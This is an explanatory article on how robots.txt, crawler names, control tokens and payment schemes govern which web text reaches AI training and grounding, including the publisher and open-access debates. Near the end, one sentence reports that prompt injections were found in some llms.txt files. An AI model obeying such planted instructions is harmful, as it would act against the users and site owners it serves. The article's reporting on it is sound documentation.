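# How website rules for crawlers decide which text reaches AI systems

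## How web text reaches AI systems and how a website can refuse

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. Search engines have run crawlers since the early 1990s, and companies that build AI systems now run them too, because language models learn from text and the public web has a great deal of it. A website's owner can use robots.txt, a public text file, to state which crawlers may fetch which pages, but obeying it is voluntary.

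Since 2023 many publishers have used robots.txt to refuse AI companies. Reliable news sites refuse far more often than unreliable ones, and almost nobody refuses Google's crawler, because the same crawler puts pages into Google Search. Publishers who refuse want control over their text and payment for it, while defenders of open access want the web to stay readable by machines. Another dispute is over companies that use one crawler for both search and AI. Much in these arguments depends on which program fetches a page, under what name, and what its operator does with the copy.

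### Five routes from a page to a model

An AI system can use the text of a web page, such as an article on a local newspaper's site, in two ways. In training, a developer uses the text to set or adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In grounding, the system fetches or looks up the page when a user asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on it. A site's owner may care about only one of these uses, since a grounded answer can link to the page and send it readers.

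Web text enters training most directly through a company's own training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The crawler requests the newspaper's robots.txt and, if the rules permit the visit, fetches and stores the article. The company later filters the stored text and trains on part of it. Anthropic treats a refusal of ClaudeBot as a signal to leave the site's "future materials" out of its training datasets, but that wording does not cover copies the company already holds.

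Another route runs through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawler, CCBot, collects pages for an archive that anyone can download. According to Common Crawl's *What is a Crawler?*, many language models draw a large portion of their training text from this archive. Developers rarely train on the raw archive. They remove menus, duplicates, unwanted languages and pages that look like junk, and often publish the result for others to reuse. One well-known example is C4, a dataset that Google researchers filtered from the archive's April 2019 crawl. Only CCBot visited the newspaper's site, so the newspaper never hears from the people who build or train on such a dataset.

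Grounding usually relies on a search index. A crawler such as OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), Claude-SearchBot (Anthropic), Googlebot or Microsoft's bingbot fetches the article in advance, and its operator adds it to an index. When somebody asks a question, the system searches the index, selects a few pages and gives their text to the model with the question. The company that answers may use another company's index. Microsoft claims that its grounding service "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market", so an article that bingbot collected may reach users through another company's assistant.

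A system can also fetch the article when a user pastes its address or asks something that calls for it. OpenAI does this under the name ChatGPT-User and Anthropic under Claude-User. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent, which its hosted agents use to navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request, according to Google's *Changelog*. The companies disagree about whether robots.txt governs such visits. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a person asked for the page. OpenAI similarly warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. The trade publication PPC Land reported that OpenAI removed an earlier commitment to follow them from its documentation on December 9, 2025. Anthropic lets a site refuse Claude-User in robots.txt like any other crawler.

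The last route is for a publisher to sell its text and deliver it directly as a licensed feed, without a crawler. The contract sets the permitted uses. A newspaper can use robots.txt to refuse every crawler and still sell the same articles to the companies that run those crawlers. Apple says its foundation models (the large general models behind its AI features) draw on material licensed from third parties, public web pages and synthetic text. According to PPC Land, Apple's July 2024 paper on those models confirmed that the training data combined licensed publisher data with pages from Apple's crawler.

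### robots.txt from 1994 to RFC 9309

In *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Illyes traces robots.txt to 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming webmaster Martijn Koster's site. Koster proposed a file that would tell them where not to go. Other webmasters contributed, search engines adopted the idea, and it worked for more than twenty years without a formal standard. Because the file was designed to address server load, its rules cover what a crawler may fetch but not what its operator may do with a page afterwards.

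In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the protocol as RFC 9309. Koster wrote it with Illyes and two others at Google. The file must sit at the top level of the site, as in `https://www.example.com/robots.txt`, and it consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user-agent lines, which give the names of the crawlers it addresses, and continues with rules that allow or disallow paths. A short file might read:

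```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

A user agent is the name a crawler uses to identify itself. The crawler sends a longer identification string with each request, and the name in robots.txt should be part of that string. To find its rules, ExampleBot looks for a group with its own name, ignoring capitalization. If several groups have that name, it merges them. It may use the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers, only if no group has its name.

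In the file above, ExampleBot has its own group, so the asterisk group does not apply to it, and it may fetch everything under `/drafts/`. A site owner who wants the general rules to apply to a named crawler must repeat them in that crawler's group.

Within a group, the crawler must follow the rule with the longest matching path, regardless of the order of the lines. Suppose ExampleBot is checking whether it may fetch `/archive/free/report.html`. `Disallow: /archive/` matches the first nine characters of that address, and `Allow: /archive/free/` matches the first fourteen, so ExampleBot may fetch the report. If an allow rule and a disallow rule tie, the allow rule should prevail. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page. Paths, unlike crawler names, are case sensitive. They can include an asterisk, which stands for any run of characters, and a dollar sign, which marks the end of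 an address.

The standard also covers failed requests for robots.txt. If the server returns an error in the 400 range, such as 404 for "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the error is in the 500 range, which means the server itself has failed, the crawler must assume that the site disallows everything. After a long outage, such as 30 days, it may treat the file as missing instead. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, also advises against using a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours in normal conditions, so a new refusal should take effect within about a day.

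Robots.txt is an opt-out system. If a site's owner has never thought about AI and has set no rules for crawlers, the protocol allows every crawler.

Some operators honour lines that the standard does not define. The most common is Crawl-delay, which sets how many seconds a crawler should wait between requests. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Anthropic both explain to site owners how to use it, and PPC Land reports that bingbot also accepts it but Googlebot ignores it.

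### Names that crawl and names that do not

GPTBot and CCBot are crawlers that visit sites, but Google-Extended is a control token. A control token is a name in robots.txt that matches no separate crawler and governs only how a company may use pages its crawlers have fetched. Google fetches pages under its existing user agents and checks the token afterwards. Apple's token, Applebot-Extended, works the same way for pages that Applebot collects.

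Control tokens exist because some companies run mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for both a search index and AI training or AI answers. A site that blocks such a crawler to avoid the AI uses also loses its search listing. A control token gives the site back some choice by attaching a condition to how its pages are used, which the 1994 robots.txt rules could not do. The table gives the main names as of December 2026.

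| Operator | Name | Kind | What it serves or governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Crawler | Training |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | Crawler | ChatGPT's search answers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Fetcher | Visits at a user's request; robots.txt may not apply |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Crawler | Training |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | Crawler | Search results in Claude |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Fetcher | Visits at a user's request; follows robots.txt |
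| Google | Googlebot | Mixed-use crawler | Google Search and its AI features; also Gemini, unless the site disallows Google-Extended |
| Google | Google-Extended | Control token | Gemini training, and grounding outside Google Search |
| Google | Google-Agent | Fetcher | Actions at a user's request; Google's fetchers of this class generally ignore robots.txt |
| Microsoft | bingbot | Mixed-use crawler | Bing search and Copilot answers; site owners limit AI use through page tags |
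| Apple | Applebot | Mixed-use crawler | Search in Siri, Spotlight and Safari; AI answers; training, unless the site disallows Applebot-Extended |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended | Control token | Training only |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | Crawler | A public archive, open to any use |

Apple's crawler, Applebot, follows the instructions for Googlebot when a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Rules that a site wrote with only Google in mind therefore also apply to Apple.

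Microsoft has relied on tags inside the page to let websites limit AI use of their text. Under guidelines that Search Engine Journal summarised in 2026, a NOARCHIVE tag keeps a page out of the answers of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and a NOCACHE tag limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. On October 30, 2026, Microsoft announced separate choices for training and for grounding, both of which leave a site eligible for Bing's results (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). The old tags stop working as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

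### A worked example

Suppose the newspaper wants to stay out of AI training and writes this file, with nothing else in it:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The site's robots.txt file names GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, and gives it a single rule, `Disallow: /`. The rule matches every page because every path on the site begins with a slash, and no allow rule with a longer path overrides it. GPTBot may therefore fetch only robots.txt. OpenAI treats the rule as an indication that it should not train its foundation models on the site's content.

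The newspaper's file has no group for OAI-SearchBot and no asterisk group, so no rules apply to that crawler. It may fetch the whole site, and the articles can appear in ChatGPT's search answers. OpenAI describes the two settings as independent and presents this combination as a way to be in search but out of training. When a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the results for both purposes, so the crawler name in the server log doesn't reliably show how the text will be used. Keeping the articles out of training depends on OpenAI following the newspaper's rule.

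Googlebot also finds no rule and fetches everything, as it did before the newspaper wrote the file. According to a June 2026 description by PPC Land, the token controls whether Google may use the copy to train future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. It does not affect whether or where the site appears in Google Search.

It also has no effect on whether the articles appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the Google Search features that answer a query with generated text drawn from web pages. Google has built a separate setting for these features in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. In July 2026 it was still testing the setting with a subset of site owners. Sites are included by default. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, the setting does not affect training, for which site owners should use Google-Extended.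 The newspaper therefore has to use both controls to keep an article out of both training and these features. Even then, Google may use the text to run Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems understand the language of queries.

CCBot finds no rule either, so the articles go into the archive, where any developer, including OpenAI and Google, can take them for training. It is unclear whether the newspaper's refusal should still apply to these copies. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover them, since it refers to the site's content and not only to what GPTBot fetched. But the rule is in a file on the newspaper's server, and someone who downloads a filtered dataset years later has no reason to look there. A document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's standards, calls this the "crawl time vs. inference time" problem. A site states its preference when a crawler visits,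 but the preference may be meant for someone else who acts later.

The newspaper has also set no rules for ClaudeBot or Applebot, so Anthropic and Apple may collect its articles for training. To refuse training by every operator in the table, it would have to add rules for ClaudeBot, Applebot-Extended and CCBot, tag its pages for Microsoft, and watch for new names. Disallowing everything under an asterisk would be simpler, but it would also block the search crawlers. A shared training signal that four of the companies endorsed in October 2026 should shorten the list as they implement it.

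### Stating a wish and enforcing it

A robots.txt file only states what a site asks of crawlers. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, also warns its customers in *robots.txt setting* that the file expresses preferences and does not technically prevent access. If a crawler ignores `Disallow: /`, the server sends it the page as it would to a reader. Anyone can read the file, so listing private paths in it can show strangers where to look.

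Terms of service are also a stated wish. They are written for human readers and cannot stop a download, so any force they have comes from contract law. Page tags are closer to robots.txt. A website can put a tag such as `nosnippet` in a page's code, or in the header the server sends with it, to specify how operators should treat that one page. Apple, for example, will not use a page with this tag as material for AI answers, though it may still list the page in search. A crawler must fetch the page to read the tag, so if robots.txt keeps the crawler away, it never sees the tag.

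The number of such signals has itself become a problem. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, counts at least ten independent mechanisms by which publishers can refuse generative AI training in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and notes that the signals on a site do not always agree. Its March 2026 guidance recommends thirteen techniques.

A site can enforce a refusal by not sending the text. It can require a login, the kind of measure Koster and colleagues recommend to anyone who needs real control over access. Apple says that Applebot does not crawl sites that require login credentials. However, a login requirement also stops casual readers and search engines. A site can instead refuse selected connections, either on its own server or through a network provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which inspects each request before it reaches the site. OpenAI treats robots.txt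 and bot protection as separate layers, advising advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt first and bot protection second.

To refuse one visitor and admit another, a site has to identify them. The user-agent string is unreliable because any scraper can call itself Googlebot, so operators publish the network addresses their crawlers use. Site owners can verify Google's crawlers by checking the user-agent string, the address the request came from, and the host name registered for that address. In May 2026 Google also documented Web Bot Auth, an experimental method that some of its crawlers and fetchers use to authenticate their requests. These checks expose a scraper that poses as a known crawler, but not one that passes for an ordinary browser. Liu, Luo and colleagues observe that few measures are designed to resist a well-funded adversary determined to scrape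 a site.

Blocking crawlers can also defeat a site's opt-out. Anthropic warns that if a site blocks the addresses its crawlers use, they may be unable to read robots.txt, so the opt-out may not hold. The robots.txt standard also lets a crawler treat the file as missing, and the whole site as open, if its request for the file returns an error in the 400 range. Firewalls commonly turn visitors away with error 403, which is in that range. A site that blocks crawlers can avoid this problem by still letting them read robots.txt.

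A firewall cannot enforce control tokens such as Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, because no crawler sends requests under those names. Googlebot requests an article in the same way whether or not Google later trains on the text, so a publisher who disallows Google-Extended is relying on Google to comply. To enforce a refusal of Gemini training without Google's cooperation, the publisher would have to block Googlebot, and the site would lose its place in Google Search.

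## The publishers' case for refusing and charging

For almost thirty years publishers let search engines copy their pages because the copying brought them readers. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), chief executive Matthew Prince summed up Google's offer as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic". Publishers could then show those visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions.

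Publishers say AI companies make the same copies and send few readers back. Someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT or an AI Overview has less reason to open the article behind it. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), Helen Havlak, publisher of the technology site The Verge, said that much of the fall in its Google traffic had "lined up pretty clearly with the rise of AI Overviews". Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc., said in 2025 that Google's share of the company's traffic had dropped from 65% to the "high 20s" in three years. "You cannot take our content to compete with us," he said, according to KnowTechie. Vogel also insisted that the company was bigger and richer than ever, so losing Google readers does not always mean losing money.

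There is good evidence that publishers are losing clicks to AI. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites two randomized experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. By mid-2026, AI Overviews appeared on about 40% of Google searches in the United States. Google had dismissed an earlier Pew Research Center analysis of browsing data, which had a similar finding, as flawed and based on a skewed set of queries, but random assignment removes much of that objection. Chatbots refer readers even less often than Google does. Liu cites work by Shi and colleagues in which a referral accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. The gap per question is probably wider, because a session can contain several questions.

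Publishers also argue that refusing access gives them bargaining power. An AI company has little reason to pay for text that it can collect for free, so a publisher has to withhold its text before it can sell it. Travel Lemming, an independent travel site, tells other site owners that they will lack leverage "until you stop giving AI bots your content for free". It adds that each additional site that blocks AI crawlers strengthens every publisher's position.

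### Pages crawled and readers sent

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, so it can count both the HTML pages that a company's crawlers and fetchers request and the page visits that arrive from that company's products. Its crawl-to-referral ratio is the first number divided by the second. Cloudflare identifies these visits by the Referer header, a line in the browser's request that shows which site the user came from. For June 2025, Cloudflare (2025) put the ratio at about 14 to 1 for Google, 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic.

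Later that year Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures, and that its new web search feature was sending sites a rapidly growing number of visitors. Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred, shown in the table, has since fallen a long way. The 2025 figures come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, as PPC Land reports them. The 2026 figures come from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), in which SEOmator, a vendor of search-optimisation tools, compiled Cloudflare's monthly data.

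| Operator | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,065 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Perplexity | 54.6 | 194.8 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |

Google's figure of 14 to 1 for June 2025 does not fit this series, and PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has never reconciled the two.

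SEOmator attributes the improvement in Anthropic's ratio in 2026 to people starting to follow the links in Claude's answers. The ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, worsened because it crawled far more. Its crawler's share of AI-bot requests rose from 0.18% in June 2026 to 2.57% in October. A publisher who blocked Anthropic in early 2025 because of its ratio would have had much less reason to do so by late 2026.

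The ratio leaves out visits from apps. Claude's app sends no Referer header, and Belson and Rhea write in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that they believe other companies' apps don't either. Cloudflare therefore undercounts referrals by an unknown amount, so PPC Land treats each published ratio as an upper bound.

OpenAI's apparent deterioration in October 2026 is an example of the same problem. SEOmator identifies visits to its own site from ChatGPT by a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. Those visits rose by 48% from September to October, while the share with a Referer header fell from about half to almost none. Over the same weeks, Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995. The timing suggests that people kept following OpenAI's links but their visits stopped carrying the header, though one site's data cannot establish what happened across the web.

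The crawling side of the ratio has problems too. Cloudflare counts requests, so a crawler that fetches one unchanged article fifty times adds fifty to the total. Cloudflare estimates in *Making AI search smarter* (Conroy) that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed. The ratio also combines an operator's training crawler, which cannot send publishers visitors, with its search crawler, which can. A publisher deciding whether to admit only the search crawler needs a figure for that crawler alone. According to PPC Land, the donor database PatronView calculated from its own server logs that Claude-SearchBot made 35,000 requests per visitor, and blocked it.

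Google's crawl-to-referral ratio does not show the loss that publishers complain about most, the loss of readers to AI Overviews. It combines clicks from ordinary search results and AI Overviews, and it also depends on how much Google crawls. The ratio was 3.8 in both January 2025 and October 2026, although AI Overviews spread to a large share of searches in that period.

### How payment would work

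Most of the known payments come from individually negotiated licensing deals. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular ones, and linked this to licensing agreements. These newspapers use robots.txt partly to keep out companies that have not signed a deal.

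Small publishers rarely get such contracts, because negotiating one costs too much for the text involved. Cloudflare has tried to build an alternative for them. In July 2025 it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default if they had neither permission nor a payment arrangement (Cloudflare, 2025). For domains new to Cloudflare, it blocks training crawlers unless the owner chooses otherwise, which reverses the default under robots.txt. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare set September 15, 2026, as the date when the default for new domains would also block AI agents on pages with advertisements.

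Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl as a private test on the same day as the default. A publisher could let each crawler in for free, block it or charge it, with one price per page for the whole domain. If a crawler without a payment arrangement requested a paid page, Cloudflare answered with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers had reserved for a future payment system and sites had hardly used. A crawler whose operator was willing to pay identified itself and signalled this in the request. Cloudflare then handled the billing, according to PPC Land. The scheme depends on blocking, since no company would pay for a page it could also get for free.

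A price per crawl does not reflect how much a crawler's operator uses a page. The operator may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every day and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare began to turn Pay Per Crawl into what it calls Pay Per Use. Ceramic.ai, a search company, offers to pay publishers when their pages appear in its results. You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Conroy calls the programme an experiment, and Cloudflare disclosed no prices. The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare "now pays publishers" when their text shapes an answer, which goes further than Cloudflare's own announcement.

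Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is a standard that lets a site state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. The site's robots.txt file points to a licence file, where the site can set a price or ask for credit. Like the rest of robots.txt, an RSL licence is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Travel Lemming counts RSL among the projects that could open licensing to sites of every size and says that the technology is ready: "We just need the AI companies to come to the table."

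There is little evidence of how much money publishers have been paid. *The Great Divergence*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss (2026), counts more than 50 deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023, and more than 500 publishers in pools that license their text collectively. The report gives no sums, and joining a pool doesn't guarantee income. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's review of its first year of default blocking by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, also gives no sums and doesn't say what publishers earned from Pay Per Crawl. It concedes that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue that publishers have lost. Raptive, which manages advertising for independent creators, tells them in *Blocking AI crawlers with Cloudflare FAQs* that no standard payment exists for them and that the terms of the large deals are not public. It still advises them to block AI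 crawlers. Raptive had not joined Pay Per Crawl, which it considers the wrong long-term model.

It is hard to judge from what the parties have disclosed whether blocking produces deals. Weiss and colleagues say that blocking has brought publishers better terms, partly because a publisher can use Cloudflare's logs to show an AI company how often its crawlers request the publisher's pages. Vogel said that People Inc.'s use of Cloudflare's blocking had brought large AI companies into talks, though none had signed yet. Both accounts are plausible, but Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, and neither account compares publishers who blocked with similar ones who did not. A large publisher with a famous archive might have won a contract without blocking.

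Publishers' leverage is also likely to be uneven. Prince argues that text is worth most to an AI company when it supplies information the company's systems lack. By that standard, an investigative paper has more leverage than a site that rewrites the day's news, because dozens of other sites carry the same facts. Refusing crawlers now also cannot recover old articles. Weiss concedes that models have already processed whatever crawlers collected before publishers restricted them.

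### What happened to publishers who blocked

Refusing may hurt a publisher even if it brings in a deal later. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tried to measure that harm on 30 large news sites, among them CNN, the New York Times and Fox News. They used archived robots.txt files to find the week in which each site first disallowed an AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites eventually did so, and about 75% blocked an OpenAI crawler. Most began blocking in the second half of 2023, so Zhao and Berman ended their main analysis before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews and search traffic became harder to interpret.

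They used a staggered difference-in-differences method. For each site that blocked, they measured the change in weekly visits from the week before the block to some week after it. They then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked by then, and averaged the results over sites that blocked at different times. Suppose visits to a newspaper fell by 10% in the six weeks after it blocked, and visits to the comparison sites fell by 3%. They would attribute the remaining 7 percentage points to blocking. This is right only if visits to the newspaper would also have fallen by 3% without the block.

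In the April 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and Berman found that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. They used traffic estimates from SimilarWeb, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of less than 1% to one of about 13%. Because the fall might only reflect fewer visits by bots, they repeated the analysis on a Comscore panel of desktop browsing in American households. Visits there fell by about 6%, but the interval runs from a fall of 14% to a rise of 2%, so the panel alone cannot rule out that blocking had no effect on human readers. A related method, synthetic difference-in-differences, puts the fall in the panel at only about 2%.

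Several checks support the view that blocking itself reduced traffic somewhat. Traffic at the blocking sites had not been diverging from traffic at the others in the months before the block, and a recent fall in traffic did not make a site more likely to block. When Zhao and Berman shuffled the blocking dates at random among the sites that blocked, none of 50 draws gave a larger fall than the real dates. They also found that 19 of the 24 sites made no other changes to robots.txt around the time of the block, and the other five made only minor ones.

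These checks cannot rule out the effects of other changes a publisher may make in the same month it takes a harder line with AI companies, such as tightening its paywall or redesigning its site, which would not appear in robots.txt. The sample also has fewer independent publishers than sites, because some sites share an owner. MarketWatch, the New York Post and the US edition of the Sun all belong to News Corp. An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, put the loss at 23% of monthly visits overall and 14% in the household panel. The headline estimate has since been revised to 7%, so the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than its size.

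It is also unclear why blocking would reduce visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting its site. They doubt that lost links explain much, because AI products sent publishers little traffic before May 2024. But blocking a training crawler affects only models trained afterwards, and those usually reach the public many months later. Any effect within six weeks would have to come mostly from systems that looked up pages live, and far fewer people used those in 2023 than do now. Fewer mentions may reduce visits, but in those months the effect looks too weak to cause a 7% loss.

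After about 20 weeks the estimated loss is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This may reflect a lack of data as much as a recovery, because the estimate stays negative and few sites without a block remain for comparison by then. The loss appears only at big sites. Among the 50 largest news sites it is again about 7%. For sites ranked from 101 to 500 the estimate is slightly positive and very uncertain, so a local newspaper has little reason to expect the same loss as CNN.

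Publishers who accept the 7% estimate may still choose to block, and Zhao and Berman acknowledge that some may give up the traffic for a stronger position in later licensing negotiations. If a publisher's income rises and falls with its visits, a deal would have to bring in about 7% of revenue to offset a lasting 7% loss of traffic. If the loss disappears after five months, a much smaller deal would be enough. Publishers can also point out that the data come from before AI Overviews, when AI answers took fewer of their readers. But AI products also send more readers now than they did in 2023, so a site that refuses them has more to lose.

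Publishers might avoid losing traffic if they blocked only training crawlers. According to Liu, a 2026 study by Lin found that news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. Many publishers would be content to block only training, because it sends them no visitors. But the answers that replace visits to news sites often depend on grounding, in which an AI system retrieves pages to base its answer on, and publishers seem to lose readers when they refuse that use.

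Competition also gives each publisher a reason not to refuse alone. If one newspaper withdraws from AI answers, the system can cite another paper's report of the same event, so the first paper takes the whole loss but shares any gain in bargaining power with every other publisher. Liu suggests this as a likely reason almost no sites left AI Overviews in the weeks after August 31, 2026, when Google let all sites leave without a penalty in search. If publishers refused together, fewer competitors could replace them, but enough would have to join that an AI company could not answer questions about the day's news from the remaining sites.

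## The case for keeping the web open to machines

When publishers refuse crawlers, they also shut out people who crawl for reasons unrelated to selling AI products. Academic researchers, web archivists, Common Crawl, digital-rights groups and developers who publish their training data depend on automated access to pages. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that crawling helps watchdog organisations find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and helps shoppers compare prices. Noble called many of the publishers' economic worries understandable. Supporters of open access mostly object that refusals keep out the wrong crawlers and leave the richest companies with the best access.

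### From one refusal to a closed web

The argument starts from the fact that a robots.txt rule cannot specify a purpose, such as allowing research but not commercial training. If a local newspaper disallows CCBot to keep its articles out of commercial models, it also keeps them from a linguist who studies regional dialect in Common Crawl's archive. Control tokens do specify a use, but each applies to only one company.

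Publishers who tire of adding new names to a blocklist may switch to a list of crawlers they admit. Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and let in only approved ones (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). Such a list is easier to maintain, but it initially blocks any unfamiliar crawler that the publisher classes as an AI bot. A university project would have to ask each publisher separately for access.

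*Different annual statistics of the Common Crawl robots.txt web archives*, a PaDaS Lab study of archived robots.txt files, found that the rules favour Googlebot and two of Google's advertising crawlers, while CCBot and GPTBot face increasing blocks. If sites treat a small search engine's crawler like CCBot, that search engine has to build its index from fewer pages than Google has.

The last step in the argument concerns money. Once a publisher has closed its text to crawlers, a licence may be the only way to get it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A large AI company might pay some of that, but a university could not. This step is weaker than the others, because a publisher can sell to companies and still admit researchers for free. But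 the publisher would then have to vet each request, which is more work than refusing everyone.

### The Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Its Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion copies and lets anyone see how a page looked on an earlier date. Some publishers now restrict it because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the copies.

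The Guardian limited the Internet Archive's access after finding in its server logs that the Archive was a frequent crawler. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the paper excluded itself from the interfaces that let software retrieve archived copies and filtered its articles out of the Wayback Machine's search by web address. Its regional homepages and topic pages still appear there. The New York Times blocked the Archive's crawlers outright and, at the end of 2025, disallowed one of them in robots.txt. Reddit had barred the Archive earlier that year. Techdirt's Mike Masnick says Reddit did so because it wanted to sell the same posts to AI companies.

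In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, owned 87% of them, or about 210, so most of the total reflects one company's decision. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported that by May Nieman Lab had found more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited the Archive's access. Many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers. The two counts cover different sets of sites, so they can't show how fast the practice grew, although Techdirt says the number soared in four months. The range of owners is better evidence that the practice has spread beyond USA Today Co.

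Local reporters are among those who lose access. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering a part of New York State that has few working newspapers, told fellow petitioners that the work depends on old articles from defunct outlets. Archived copies also show when a publisher has quietly changed a story. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

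Web pages disappear even without disputes over AI. The Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. An analysis by the Archive's own data scientist found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study. Publishers' blocks on the Wayback Machine will add to the gaps in its collection, including gaps in newspapers that historians are likely to want.

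It is unclear how much text AI companies take from the Wayback Machine. None of the publishers that Nieman Lab interviewed could name a company that had taken its articles this way, and the Guardian said it had not documented any cases. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, limits the rate of requests, restricts bulk downloads and watches for scraping. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, calls the Archive "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies.

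The Archive goes too far in concluding that the publishers' concerns are unfounded. Publishers cannot see who reads copies on the Archive's servers, so their lack of proof is weak evidence that no scraping happens. The Next Web also cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets. That finding makes the publishers' concerns reasonable, but it does not show how much news text reached the datasets through the Archive or whether the Archive's current limits would prevent this.

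EFF argues that publishers should settle their dispute with AI companies in court and leave archivists out of it. It also thinks AI companies have a strong case that training on copyrighted text is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Publishers who expect to lose on that point have little reason to wait for a judgment.

### Common Crawl's researchers and its AI customers

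Common Crawl offers archived web pages in bulk, while the Wayback Machine mostly shows them one at a time, which makes Common Crawl more useful to both researchers and AI developers. By its own count, more than 10,000 research papers have cited its datasets. In 2026 its staff used the archive to check text colours on 240 leading sites and found that four in ten colour pairings fell short of accessibility thresholds. They also examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models, and found a few that contained prompt injections, instructions meant to take control of the model.

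Many large sites now block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that CCBot had become the scraper most widely blocked by the top 1,000 websites. In October 2026, a vendor that tracks crawlers reported that 25% of top sites had robots.txt rules for CCBot (Known Agents, *What is CCBot?*), though such rules can either allow or block a crawler.

So far these refusals have had little visible effect on the archive's size. Common Crawl collected 2.29 billion pages in November 2025 and 2.2 billion in November 2026. The greater risk for researchers is that the mix of pages in the archive will change. A study of how American newspapers cover vaccines, for example, would miss the papers that refuse CCBot, and a bigger sample of other sites would not replace them.

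Researchers may not know which sites are missing. *Web Crawl Refusals* searched a late-2023 crawl for sites that did not disallow CCBot in robots.txt but refused it by other means. Such refusals take many forms and are hard to tell from ordinary errors. The study describes them as a potential source of bias in research data but does not establish how many published results they have distorted.

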